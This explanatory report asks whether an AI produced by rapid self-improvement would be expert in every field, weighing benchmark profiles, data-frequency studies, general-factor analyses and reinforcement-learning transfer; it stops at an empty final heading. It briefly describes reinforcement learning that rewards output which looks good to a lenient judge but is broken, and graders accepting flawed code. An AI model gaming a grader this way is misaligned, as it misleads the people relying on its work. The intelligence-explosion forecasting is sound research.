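# Would an AI produced by rapid self-improvement be expert in every field, or only where training data are plentiful?

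## What the question asks, and the terms needed to answer it

The leading AI companies are trying to automate their own AI research. Suppose that one of them succeeds, and its new system outperforms every human researcher in machine learning, the branch of computer science concerned with programs that learn from data. A manufacturer then asks the system to run a bottling line, and the founder of a young company asks it to negotiate a Series B, usually the second large round of funding from venture investors. The system was trained on a lot of writing about both jobs but has never done either. It might perform as well as the best plant managers and dealmakers, or only as well as a novice who has read a textbook.

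Rapid self-improvement by AI is a less remote possibility than it was two years ago. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the AI company Anthropic showing that the share of its approved code written by AI systems rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. These are the company's own figures, and writing code is only part of research, but they make it reasonable to ask what else a system would be good at if it became very good at AI research.

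### How a model acquires a skill

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (the weights) that turn an input into an output. Training changes the weights a little at a time to improve the outputs. Most training consists of predicting text. The training program gives the model the start of a passage, has it assign a probability to each possible next word, and then adjusts the weights to make the actual next word more probable. After trillions of such steps, the model has learned a great deal of what people have written down.

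Companies then add expert demonstrations. A skilled person records the steps of a task, and the model is trained to produce similar steps. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for this purpose, according to *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), a Forethought essay by Tom Davidson, one of Chan's co-authors.

Another method is reinforcement learning (RL). An RL environment is a simulated task in which a model acts, receives a score and trains on it, which makes the moves that led to high scores more likely. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains this with a video game in which the model captures creatures, fights and trades for points, potentially over billions of rounds. Similarly, in a programming environment, the model has to rebuild an existing piece of software, and tests check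 the result.

Each of these methods needs something from the field in question, whether text, recordings of the work or a task that a program can score. Companies can also use synthetic data, which AI systems produce, but those systems must get the content from somewhere. The bottling line has plenty of manuals but very few records of what an operator decided when the filler jammed. Records are scarce for the negotiation too. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) says "There is no Github for closing a Series B". GitHub is the website where programmers keep their code in public.

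A model can also learn without any change to its weights. If the plant manager gives it the production line's fault log, its answers may improve while the log remains in its input. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it is one way a finished system might learn a trade on the job.

### How AI research might speed itself up

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI systems doing AI research, that compresses years of advances into months or less. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations concerning the first ultraintelligent machine* (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. The puzzle about the bottling line cannot arise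 on Good's definition, because his machine surpasses people at all intellectual activities before the explosion begins. Today's companies, by contrast, are aiming to automate AI research first.

Chan and colleagues concentrate on a software-driven intelligence explosion, which comes from better algorithms, data and code while the stock of computer chips stays roughly fixed. They describe a loop in which AI systems get better and faster at AI R&D (the research and engineering used to build and improve AI systems), in effect giving a company a larger research staff. That staff then produces better systems, which enlarge it further. New chips take years to make, whereas a company can use an improved model in its own laboratory almost at once.

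The size of the staff is estimated by dividing the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) a company can generate in a day by the number a model produces in a researcher's working day. OpenAI alone has the computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. In one set of research tasks, models produced about 5 × 10^5 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a working day. Dividing gives twenty million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow a factor of ten either way, and they assume that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than present ones. Even the low end, two million, is far more than the thousands of people whom frontier companies employ.

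How an AI's self-improvement speeds up depends on how much each gain adds to the next. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, illustrated this with bonds in *Hard Takeoff* (2008). An investor who spends the interest gains a fixed amount each year, so y = mt. If the investor buys more bonds with it instead, the yearly gain is proportional to the total so far, so dy/dt = my and y grows as e^(mt). Yudkowsky thought that nobody could calculate the real curve for AI. Diminishing returns, scarce computing power and slow training runs would all slow the growth.

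In this loop, AI systems use their skill at AI research to build systems that are better at it. Skill at running a bottling line plays no part. Davidson expects companies to train their systems during an explosion on AI R&D, on neighbouring fields such as mathematics, software engineering and computer security, and on general abilities such as problem solving and computer use. They would have little reason to include bottling. However, "software" in these discussions covers data as well as algorithms, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that most past software progress came from better data. If so, the loop itself may depend on data more than talk of algorithms suggests.

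Davidson divides the road from here into phases, and the division is useful even to someone who rejects his conclusions.

- **Scaling.** Companies continue much as they have recently, until AI systems match people at AI R&D. Davidson's test for a match is whether a company would make about as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers, the latter working without any AI developed after 2020.
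- **Software intelligence explosion.** Inside a data centre, skill at AI R&D rises very rapidly. Skill at far-flung jobs may rise much more slowly.
- **Broad deployment.** AI systems become expert in thousands of particular lines of work by learning from data about each.

The bottling line belongs to the broad deployment phase. Anyone who expects rapid self-improvement to make an AI expert in every field will think that little remains for that phase beyond agreeing on contracts.

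### Skill levels and missing data

A system has reached expert level in a field when it is at least as good as an experienced practitioner at the field's real tasks. Passing the field's examinations is not enough. A system is at novice level when it is no better at those tasks than a person who has read about the work but not practised it, so a novice may know a great deal. A system's capability profile is its level of skill in each field, and the profile is uneven when the levels differ widely. A field is data-rich if it offers many usable records of the work or many ways to practise it with feedback, and data-poor if it offers few of either.

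Davidson, who credits the breakdown to Herbie Bradley, says data can fall short in quantity, quality or coverage. Quantity is how much data there is of a kind the model has already trained on, such as encyclopaedia articles. Quality is how skilled the work in the data is. An expert's step-by-step solution to a hard mathematics problem is better data than a weak student's attempt. Coverage is which skills the data show at all. A company might have thousands of finished financial spreadsheets but no record of an analyst building one, so its data wouldn't show how the work is done.

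The familiar worry that AI companies will run out of internet text is about the quantity of data. The bottling line has a problem of coverage, meaning that the training data contain too little about it, and another million encyclopaedia articles would barely help.

How much the gap matters depends on the learner. Sample efficiency is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given skill. If an apprentice can run the line after three months beside an operator, and a model needs recordings from a thousand operators, the apprentice is far more sample-efficient. Transfer is improvement in one field caused by training in another, as would happen if practice at debugging programs made a model better at tracing a fault in the filler.

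Forethought treats weak sample efficiency and weak generalisation from one situation to another (transfer) as a single weakness, because both make a system perform poorly where data are scarce. That is reasonable for Davidson's purposes, but a forecaster should keep the two apart. Transfer could help on the bottling line even with no bottling data, whereas sample efficiency only reduces the amount of data required. A thousandfold gain in sample efficiency cuts the number of recordings needed from a million to a thousand, but Reed insists that it does not help if there are no recordings.

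### The first day and the months after

"Would the system be an expert in every field?" could mean what the system can do when its rapid self-improvement ends and it is first switched on, or what it can do after some months of learning a trade. People often argue about one and draw conclusions about the other. Performance on the first day depends on transfer and on which skills the training data happened to cover. Later performance also depends on sample efficiency and on whether the system has access to the relevant data, so a system that is very poor at bottling at first could become excellent at it within months.

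Much of the confusion comes from the word "AI", which can refer to a trained model or to a learning algorithm. A trained model is a network with the particular skills it acquired in training. A learning algorithm is the procedure that turns data into those skills. Davidson's example is AlphaZero, a game-playing system. Training a network on chess does not teach it to play Go, but the AlphaZero procedure can produce a strong player of either game. According to Transformer, AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours of training.

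So if the observation that AI generalises poorly is about trained models, it is evidence about what the AI can do on its first day, but it leaves open what the AI could learn in the following months. Davidson accepts it as a strong argument that the network produced by an intelligence explosion would not immediately replace workers in every job, but he denies that it counts against the learning algorithm. Likewise, AlphaZero's versatility does not show that any single network can do a job it never practised. Board games are also easy to learn from because their rules provide unlimited practice and an exact score, neither of which is available in a negotiation with investors.

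### An older form of the dispute

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated a closely related question on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008, and again in person in 2011. The stated topic in 2011 was whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. The underlying disagreement was about what intelligence is. Yudkowsky thought that it rests on a few general insights, and that a machine that found them would pull ahead of everyone else. Hanson thought it was mostly a large stock of separately acquired content.

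In *Hard Takeoff* Yudkowsky expected the break to come once an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do, "whatever its inexperience in various domains". Hanson (2011), in *Debating Yudkowsky*, wrote that this would require a machine to become so good at learning that it could start out knowing almost nothing and, after a few weeks, know more than the rest of the world put together. Even the boldest position in the debate therefore required an extraordinary learning algorithm, but not expertise on the first day.

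Yudkowsky's evidence included the common factor in human intelligence. People who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others, which suggests some shared machinery. Hanson replied that the correlation could come from how people choose partners, or from a general resource in brain chemistry, rather than from a special design that only clever people have. Yudkowsky also pointed to humans' dominance over chimpanzees, which Hanson attributed to culture, because it let people accumulate small insights over generations.

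Hanson also relied on Douglas Lenat, who built an early self-improving program named Eurisko. Lenat concluded from it that the main obstacle was missing content, since the more one knows, the faster one can learn. He went on to build CYC, a vast database of knowledge entered by hand. Hanson defended Lenat's reasoning in *I Heart CYC*, a post of December 2008, but conceded in 2011 that CYC still did not learn fast. He has kept the general view, and says in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general.

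The evidence so far partly supports both men. Today's models come from fairly general learning methods, as Yudkowsky expected, but those methods have worked on an enormous stock of human writing, which fits Hanson's view. About fifteen years after the debate began, a commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of the two men's predictions, judged Hanson right about human content because the leading systems relied so heavily on imitating experts. That judgment is now somewhat dated, since Chan and colleagues describe more recent progress in mathematics and coding that came from models making their own attempts and learning from whether they succeeded. But a program can check attempts quickly in these fields, so this progress is little evidence that the same approach would work for bottling lines.

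### Where people stand now

Some writers expect a system that is strong in every field. In the scenario *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, automating coding leads within a year to systems "vastly better than the best humans at every cognitive task" (quoted in Reed).

Davidson expects the AI's abilities to be uneven across fields at first but to even out soon. He thinks the intelligence explosion will produce a learning algorithm that is about as sample-efficient as a person or better, and that AI systems in competitive industries will then learn to do most work within about a year.

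Reed expects AI systems to remain more capable in some fields than in others until deployment supplies the missing data, because much of what they would need to practise on won't exist until they are working in the economy. Chan and colleagues leave the question open, but allow that AI systems could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before they are superhuman in general.

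Davidson and Reed therefore roughly agree about the manufacturer's first day with the new system. They disagree about the year that follows, and about whether a data centre cut off from the wider economy could produce such a good learner at all.

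## How closely the skills of today's models follow the supply of data

Reed argues that AI's abilities are uneven because models become good at whatever they practise, so their strengths and weaknesses mostly reflect their training data. If Reed is right, today's models should already be strong in data-rich fields and weak in data-poor ones, so the claim can be tested without waiting for an intelligence explosion.

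### Drawing a capability profile

A capability profile requires a list of fields and, for each field, a recent score, a human standard for comparison, and a rating of how much data is available.

A forecaster should write the list before looking for scores. Most scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking them, and people tend to write benchmarks where tasks are easy to set and mark. A forecaster who started from published benchmarks would miss the bottling line. Even benchmarks meant to cover paid work in general leave much of it out. The Remote Labor Index (RLI), which tests AI systems on real freelance projects, draws on 23 of the 64 categories of work on the freelancing site Upwork. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, it excludes physical labour, direct dealings with clients, and work whose results take a long time to judge. GDPx,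 a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, leaves out government, real estate and insurance because the firm wants to track the fields where the best models will have the most impact. These choices are reasonable, but they remove much of the work one would expect to be data-poor. The forecaster should still list the bottling line and leave its score blank.

The scores should come from realistic tasks, marked by someone who can tell good work from bad. Reed notes that the people who maintain software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming benchmark. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a similar problem with the RLI, which the centre built with Scale AI. The centre tried to replace its human judges with an AI judge, which it calibrated on four older systems until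 it agreed with the humans on a success rate of about 3%. On two newer models, the AI judge was much more lenient than the humans. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the humans passed 6.25%, and it passed 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while the humans passed 8.33%. The AI judge still put the models in nearly the right order, so automatic marks can show which model is ahead even when they overstate success rates by a factor of two to three.

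The RLI has an unusually clear human standard. Each project comes with the work of the freelancer who originally did it, and the AI passes if a reasonable client would accept its version as at least as good. Each project is therefore close to a test of expert-level work on that one task. Many other benchmarks report only a percentage. A model that scores 70% on a test of office software could be above expert level or far below it, depending on whether an experienced clerk would score 60% or 99%.

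When rating a field's data, the forecaster should count only records of the work itself, so bottling would still get a low rating even if there were a thousand textbooks on it. Reed compares learning from writing about the work to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Programming is the exception, because the text programmers write is itself the work. The forecaster should also rate the data before looking at the models' scores, to avoid calling a field "data-poor" just because models do badly in it.

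### The profile in late 2026

OpenAI published a long table of scores by field when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra, its successor, came out in November. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts the successor 5 points higher on a combined index, so the September scores are a little lower than the best systems would score.

Research mathematics has the highest score of any field considered here. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, compared with 83.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also credits Astra with helping to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart. The best earlier bound was 240. These are a company's claims about its own product, but OpenAI published the proof, so mathematicians can check it.

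Astra scored lower in programming, with 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which sets tasks to complete through a computer's command line, and 74.1% on DeepSWE, another software benchmark. The makers of a benchmark choose how hard the tasks are, and they usually choose tasks that current models often fail. Percentages on different benchmarks therefore can't be compared directly, so the lower scores don't establish that Astra is worse at programming than at mathematics. This seriously limits any attempt to profile a model's skills across fields.

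OSWorld 2.0 tests computer use, which means working by looking at a screen, clicking and typing. Astra spent about 40 minutes on each task and scored 72.6%, while GPT-5.6 Sol spent about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%. Astra's score includes partial credit and covers only the tasks that run without internet access, so it is not the percentage of tasks Astra finished.

The best systems tested still fail most freelance projects, though they complete far more than before. When Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the RLI, the best system completed 2.5% of projects to a professional standard. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, or about 38 of 240 projects. With so few projects, sampling error alone is about five percentage points either way. Scale AI's ranking has no entry for Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 or any GPT-6 model, so the best current systems may well do better.

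The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours, and the projects range from architecture and animation to audio and data analysis. One client wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's 3D model was much better than those of earlier systems, but the Center for AI Safety on close inspection judged it unprofessional because the prongs were crude. The early systems most often failed by producing amateurish work or leaving parts out, but they succeeded at some sound effects, logos, reports and data retrieval.

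On the RLI, a model's success rate stays flat, or even rises slightly, as projects take humans longer, so the amount of human labour in a job is a poor guide to whether current AI can do it. Transcribing music can be a job that a professional does quickly but a model can't do, while the model finishes some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

Other tests of professional work are harder to interpret. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, sets knowledge-work tasks from many occupations. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed it alongside the RLI and APEX-Agents. They expect progress on all three to be accompanied by real usefulness, but the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not show that AI could take over a whole profession. OpenAI now uses an internal follow-up with longer assignments.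 IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor on this follow-up, but the gain is hard to interpret without the scores themselves.

Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report harsher results in *GDPx*. The best model scored just 12% across eleven fields, and nearly every model scored exactly zero in finance and law. They also argue that GDPval has become inadequate for current models, although they have a rival benchmark to promote. The zeros deserve some caution because GDPx has only 206 tasks, an average of about 19 per field. A model that could do one such task in ten would still fail all 19, with one attempt at each, about 14% of the time. The makers also wanted tasks that the best models can rarely solve, so a zero in law partly reflects how hard they made the law tasks.

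Robotics needs separate entries for planning and for physical work. AA-Robotics v0.1, a research preview from Artificial Analysis, measures how well language models understand, plan and act in the real world. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75. Actual robots are less impressive. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes them as struggling in unstructured environments, except for autonomous vehicles, which have reached mass deployment with promising early safety records. Driving is also the part of robotics for which companies have recorded an enormous amount of practice, which fits Reed's account. But heavy investment and fairly standard road rules may also have helped.

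The table lists the results beside two ratings, one for how plentiful records of the work are and one for how easily a program can mark the work. Both ratings are rough judgements.

| Field | Recent result | Records of the work itself | Automatic marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics | 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (OpenAI) | Many: published proofs | Good: known answers, formal proofs |
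| Software | 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (OpenAI) | Many: public code | Good: tests, though they miss poor style and design |
| Computer use | 72.6%, partial credit, on OSWorld 2.0 (OpenAI) | Some recordings; simulated practice is possible | Fairly good |
| Freelance projects | 15.8% on the RLI (Center for AI Safety) | Many finished products, few records of how people made them | Poor |
| Finance and law | About zero on GDPx (Kan and colleagues) | Many documents, but private working papers | Mixed |
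| Physical robotics | Weak in unstructured settings (Stanford HAI) | Few, except for driving | Slow and costly |
| Running a bottling line | No benchmark | Few | Good on site: bottles filled, hours lost |

Reed's account loosely fits the table, since the fields in the top rows have plentiful records and most of those in the bottom rows do not. Law is harder for him to explain, because lawyers work almost entirely in text and courts publish a great deal of it. He could reply that published judgments leave out the drafts, phone calls and abandoned arguments that led to them. That may be right, but it also shows how easy it is to revise a judgment of how plentiful a field's data are after seeing how well models perform in it.

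### Studies that count the data

Informal comparisons of whole fields give only limited evidence about the effect of data, because fields differ in many other ways. Some researchers have instead counted how often particular items appeared in a model's training data and checked whether the model handled the common ones better.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject and the answer of each of many trivia questions. BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and over 55% when there were around ten thousand. Rare facts might be harder for some other reason, so the researchers also deleted the relevant documents for certain questions and retrained a smaller model from scratch. Its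 accuracy on those questions fell, which is evidence that the link between documents and accuracy is causal.

The relation is roughly log-linear, which means that accuracy rises in a straight line when the number of documents, n, rises by equal multiples:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(n)

BLOOM gained about thirty points between ten documents and ten thousand, which is three tenfold increases, so b is about ten points. Within the line's range, each further gain of ten points requires ten times as many documents in total. Going from 25% to 35% takes about 90 extra documents, while going from 55% to 65% takes about 90,000. The line cannot continue forever, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

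Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues found the same pattern with pictures in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024). They counted how often about 4,000 concepts, such as particular animals or objects, appeared in five sets of training images and captions. They compared these counts with how well 34 models could recognise, retrieve or draw the concepts. Performance rose linearly only as frequency grew exponentially. The pattern held when they allowed for similarity between training and test images.

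Both studies used models that are now old, and both concern a kind of learning in which data ought to matter most. A model can't work out an obscure poet's birthplace by reasoning, so it must guess if it hasn't read it, but a model that understands pumps and valves can work out some of what is wrong with a faulty bottling line. The log-linear relation is therefore good evidence about facts and recognisable objects, and weaker evidence about trades. Kandpal and colleagues also found that accuracy depended much less on training frequency when the model received a relevant document along with the question. In-context learning can therefore make up for some missing training data when such a document is available.

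Comparing languages allows a closer test of skill, because the same task can be set in a common language and a rare one. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on the same 11,829 exam questions, translated into 29 languages. The models did well in languages with plenty of training text and markedly worse in those with little, with gaps of up to 24.3%. Since the subject matter and correct answers didn't change, the gaps must come from the language or from flaws in translation.

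Programming languages give a much starker result. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested models on programming problems in five esoteric languages, which hobbyists invented mostly as puzzles or jokes. Public code in these languages is thousands of times scarcer than public code in Python. Models that scored 85–95% on standard programming benchmarks scored 0–11% on equivalent problems in these languages, and solved none above the easiest level.

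The esoteric languages are difficult for people too, so this result doesn't prove that the models only memorised Python and never learned to program. A program that takes one line in Python may need hundreds of symbols in Brainfuck, and a good human programmer would make many mistakes writing it. A fairer test would use an invented language that is as convenient as Python but has no public code. The models are also from early 2026 at the latest, and later ones may do much better.

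Together, the two studies suggest that scarce data reduces performance much more on some tasks than on others. A physics question in a rare human language uses physics that the model has already learned in English, so only the wording is unfamiliar. In Brainfuck, the model has already learned the algorithm but has to build it from steps that were rare in its training data. How well a skill transfers from other data therefore matters as much as the amount of data on the task itself.

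OpenAI's security tests provide another comparison within a single field. In ExploitBench, a model must turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. Because these old vulnerabilities might have been in the models' training data, OpenAI built another version using vulnerabilities from June to August 2026. Astra's score fell to 39.0% and Sol's to 5.5%. The new vulnerabilities may also be harder, so familiarity with the old ones may not explain the whole drop. Astra scored 88.0% on SRE-Bench, a second new test, in which it had to work out a program's logic without its source code, so a strong model can still score high on some unfamiliar material.

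### Scores that rise together

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the rest. This is the main statistical evidence against Reed, because if each skill simply followed its own supply of data, one would expect models to be strong in different areas, depending on what their makers had collected.

Epoch AI used rank correlations to measure how similarly different benchmarks order AI models. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the order on one doesn't help predict the order on the other. The median across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. Epoch's summary gives a median of 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, such as mathematics and programming. Its description of the analysis swaps these last two figures, but the summary's version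 matches Epoch's conclusion that the two are nearly the same.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for a single factor behind the scores. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. That sum accounted for about half of the variation. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4 to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. One would expect this pattern if models differed mainly in one general ability.

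Half of the variation is a lot, and anyone who believes that skill comes from practice alone has to explain it. But it is much weaker evidence than it might seem that a self-improved AI would be expert in every field.

The biggest problem is that correlation ignores the level of skill. Suppose three successive models score 60%, 80% and 98% in mathematics, and 1%, 2% and 3% at running a factory. The rank correlation between the two skills is 1, but the best model is still useless in the factory. A general factor can therefore appear across models even when each model's skills are very uneven. Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, whereas people who talk about artificial general intelligence often mean the number of things a system can do.

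Another problem is that models released years apart will rank in nearly the same order on almost any benchmark, because the later ones had more computing power and more data of every kind. Epoch's data for one benchmark cover models from 2019 to 2025, and it warns that such long spans produce high correlations. A correlation among models released within the same few months would be more informative, but there are few such models. Epoch also had to fill in missing scores using the five most similar models, which could make the data look more one-dimensional than they are.

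The choice of benchmarks matters most for this report's question. The heaviest weights in Epoch's first component are mostly on tests of science questions, competition mathematics and programming, which every leading company trains for and can get data for. Suppose a model's score in a field is the sum of its general ability, which has a variance of 4 across models, and a part that depends on its maker's data for that field. The data parts are independent of general ability and of one another. If all companies have similar data, the data part might have a variance of only 1, and the correlation between two such fields is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. If some companies have excellent data and others have none, the data part might have a variance of 16, and the correlation drops to 4/(4 + 16), or 0.2. General ability contributes the same variance in both cases, but it looks dominant on the first set of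 benchmarks because the companies' data do not differ much.

Epoch frames the dispute as one between two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and a developer has to pay for each. Scores still rise together in the contingent world, because customers want a model that can do everything and developers therefore pay for all the abilities. AlphaGo, which could only play Go, is an example of the contingent pattern, while early language models fit the deep one, since they were trained on fairly unselected web text and beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

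Epoch leans slightly towards the contingent world because it found a second, smaller component after removing the general factor. Models that scored high on this component tended to be better at tasks that involve acting over many steps, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch's title calls it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a result. Epoch admits that the component was only borderline significant. It regards the companies' heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence, although they might buy such data even if training carried over well from one skill to another.

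More recent results support the same conclusion. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the score on Terminal-Bench Science rose from 22.4% to 64.6%, and the score for reading printed string quartets rose from 0.19 to 0.84 out of 1. But the score on LifeSciBench, a life-science test, rose only from 59.9% to 60.3%, and the score on OpenAI's internal medicinal chemistry test rose from 47.4% to 49.3%. If one ability lay behind all these scores, the last two should have improved more, because neither was close to 100%. Some benchmarks may contain faulty questions that limit every model's score, and some respond more sharply to a small gain in ability, but it is still hard to explain changes this different by a single ability. OpenAI says that Astra combined advances in computer use with targeted training for professional environments.

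Present models can lead in one part of technical work and trail in a neighbouring part. SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* covers AI research along with other fields, so its results help show how a model that is very good at AI research does at other work. Kan and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra won the recursive self-improvement tasks convincingly, yet it came third overall with 9.6, behind Claude Opus 5.5 with 12.0 and Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9. This is partly because safety filters stopped Astra from doing some of the work in biology, security and AI alignment. But Opus 5.5 faced such filters too, and it was also the best model in chip design, hardware design and quantitative trading, where the filters do not apply. At the end of November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* but called it bad at software engineering.

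### Separating data from ease of marking

If models are strongest in mathematics and programming, any of several features of those fields could be the reason. Both have plentiful training data, but a program can also check the answers, companies will pay well for the skills, and the work is done entirely on a computer. The difference matters because models might improve quickly through practice in a field that has little data but a reliable way to score answers.

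Two alternative explanations, that models do well at digital work and that they do well at commercially valuable work, look too simple by themselves. Every project in the RLI is digital, yet the best recorded success rate is 15.8%, so digital work is not automatically easy for AI. Finance and law are among the most valuable skills a company could sell, yet nearly all models score zero in both on GDPx. Companies can buy data and training environments, but apparently they have not bought enough in these fields.

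Ease of grading is a stronger rival explanation for where models do well. The web has vast numbers of floor plans, logos and animations, yet models still produce poor ones. In one RLI project, the client wanted a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and malformed. A judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model in the right software and inspecting it, which AI judges cannot yet do reliably. Reinforcement learning with such a judge would reward the attractive picture. Models may therefore lag in architecture because companies can't score the work reliably, even if they have the drawings to train on.

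Something similar happens within programming, even though data are plentiful there. Tests can check whether a program works, but they are poor at checking whether it is clear or fits the rest of the project. The SWE-bench solutions that graders accept and maintainers reject tend to fail in these latter ways. Models therefore do worse by the standard that can't be checked automatically. This may be partly because the maintainers' standard is higher, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

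Esoteric programming languages vary the supply of data while keeping answers equally easy to mark. An interpreter runs a Brainfuck program as exactly as a Python program, but only Python has much public code. The very low scores in esoteric languages are therefore evidence that skill depends on the supply of data. However, a company could in principle use the interpreter to give a model unlimited practice, and none has much reason to, so the scores probably reflect a lack of practice as well as a lack of data.

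A cleaner experiment would use an invented programming language, as convenient as Python but absent from the web. Researchers would train copies of one model on a hundred, ten thousand or a million example programs. Half of the copies at each level would then also practise on problems, scored by an interpreter and hidden tests. If practice let the copies with a hundred examples catch up with the rest, examples would matter mainly as a way to get started. If those copies stayed far behind even after practice, skill would depend heavily on the number of examples. Repeating the experiment with a less reliable score would show how much the benefit of practice depends on accurate scoring. The experiment would cost far less than training a leading model, and because the researchers invented the language, they would know exactly how much of it the model had seen.

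Epoch proposes an easier check on the general factor, which is to find a benchmark for something unusual and see whether scores on it rise with scores on the others. It points out that nobody outside the companies knows what is unusual for a model, because they don't know the training data. Benchmarks that top models fail also attract more attention, which distorts the sample. ARC-AGI-3, which uses unfamiliar games, is one attempt at such a test, though it measures learning speed more than existing knowledge.

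The bottling line and the Series B negotiation both have very few records, but performance on the bottling line is much easier to score. A plant can count the bottles filled each hour and the hours lost to jams, so a system on site would get a usable score the same day. A founder may not learn for years whether the terms were good, and will never learn what another negotiator would have got from the same investors. If ease of scoring explains most of the pattern in today's models' skills, they should improve at the bottling line soon after someone lets them practise there, while their negotiating should continue to lag.

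## Whether training in one field improves others

How well a self-improved system ran a bottling line on its first day would depend heavily on how much its training in AI research, mathematics and programming helped with other work. Researchers can measure this transfer by training one of today's models in one field and testing it in others. Recent experiments mostly use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

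### Learning from checkable answers

The training program gives the model a task, such as a competition problem, and has it write several attempts. The attempts differ because the model chooses each word partly at random. A checker then scores each attempt 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In mathematics the checker compares the final answer with the stored correct answer, and in programming it runs the code on a set of tests. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) used sixteen attempts per task in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*.

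Next, the program compares the attempts with one another. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, give the formula used in GRPO, a common version of the method. An attempt with score R has the advantage

A = (R − mean score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Suppose four of the sixteen attempts are right. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The program changes the weights to make the words of the right attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable, and a limit keeps each change small. Over thousands of tasks, the model succeeds more often, although nobody has shown it a solution.

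If all sixteen attempts fail, every score equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the task. The chance of at least one success in sixteen attempts is about 81% for a model that solves the task once in ten tries, but only 0.16% for a model that solves it once in ten thousand, in which case almost all the computing power is wasted.

Developers therefore look for tasks that the model can sometimes do. Cheng and colleagues discarded any task that a strong model failed in all sixteen attempts, partly because they suspected mistakes in the answer key. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that it kept only the synthetic agent tasks that its model of that name solved at least once in a hundred attempts. Li and colleagues gave partial credit on hard logic puzzles, based on how much of the grid the model filled in correctly. A plant could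 also give partial credit on the bottling line, where a system that clears half the jams fills more bottles than one that clears none.

Expert demonstrations are another way to get a model started. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay by Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, gives this as the reason companies need so many of them. Transfer from another field could also get a model started. If debugging practice took a model from never clearing a jam on the line to clearing one in twenty, it could learn the rest by practicing there.

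### Drawing out skills that the model already has

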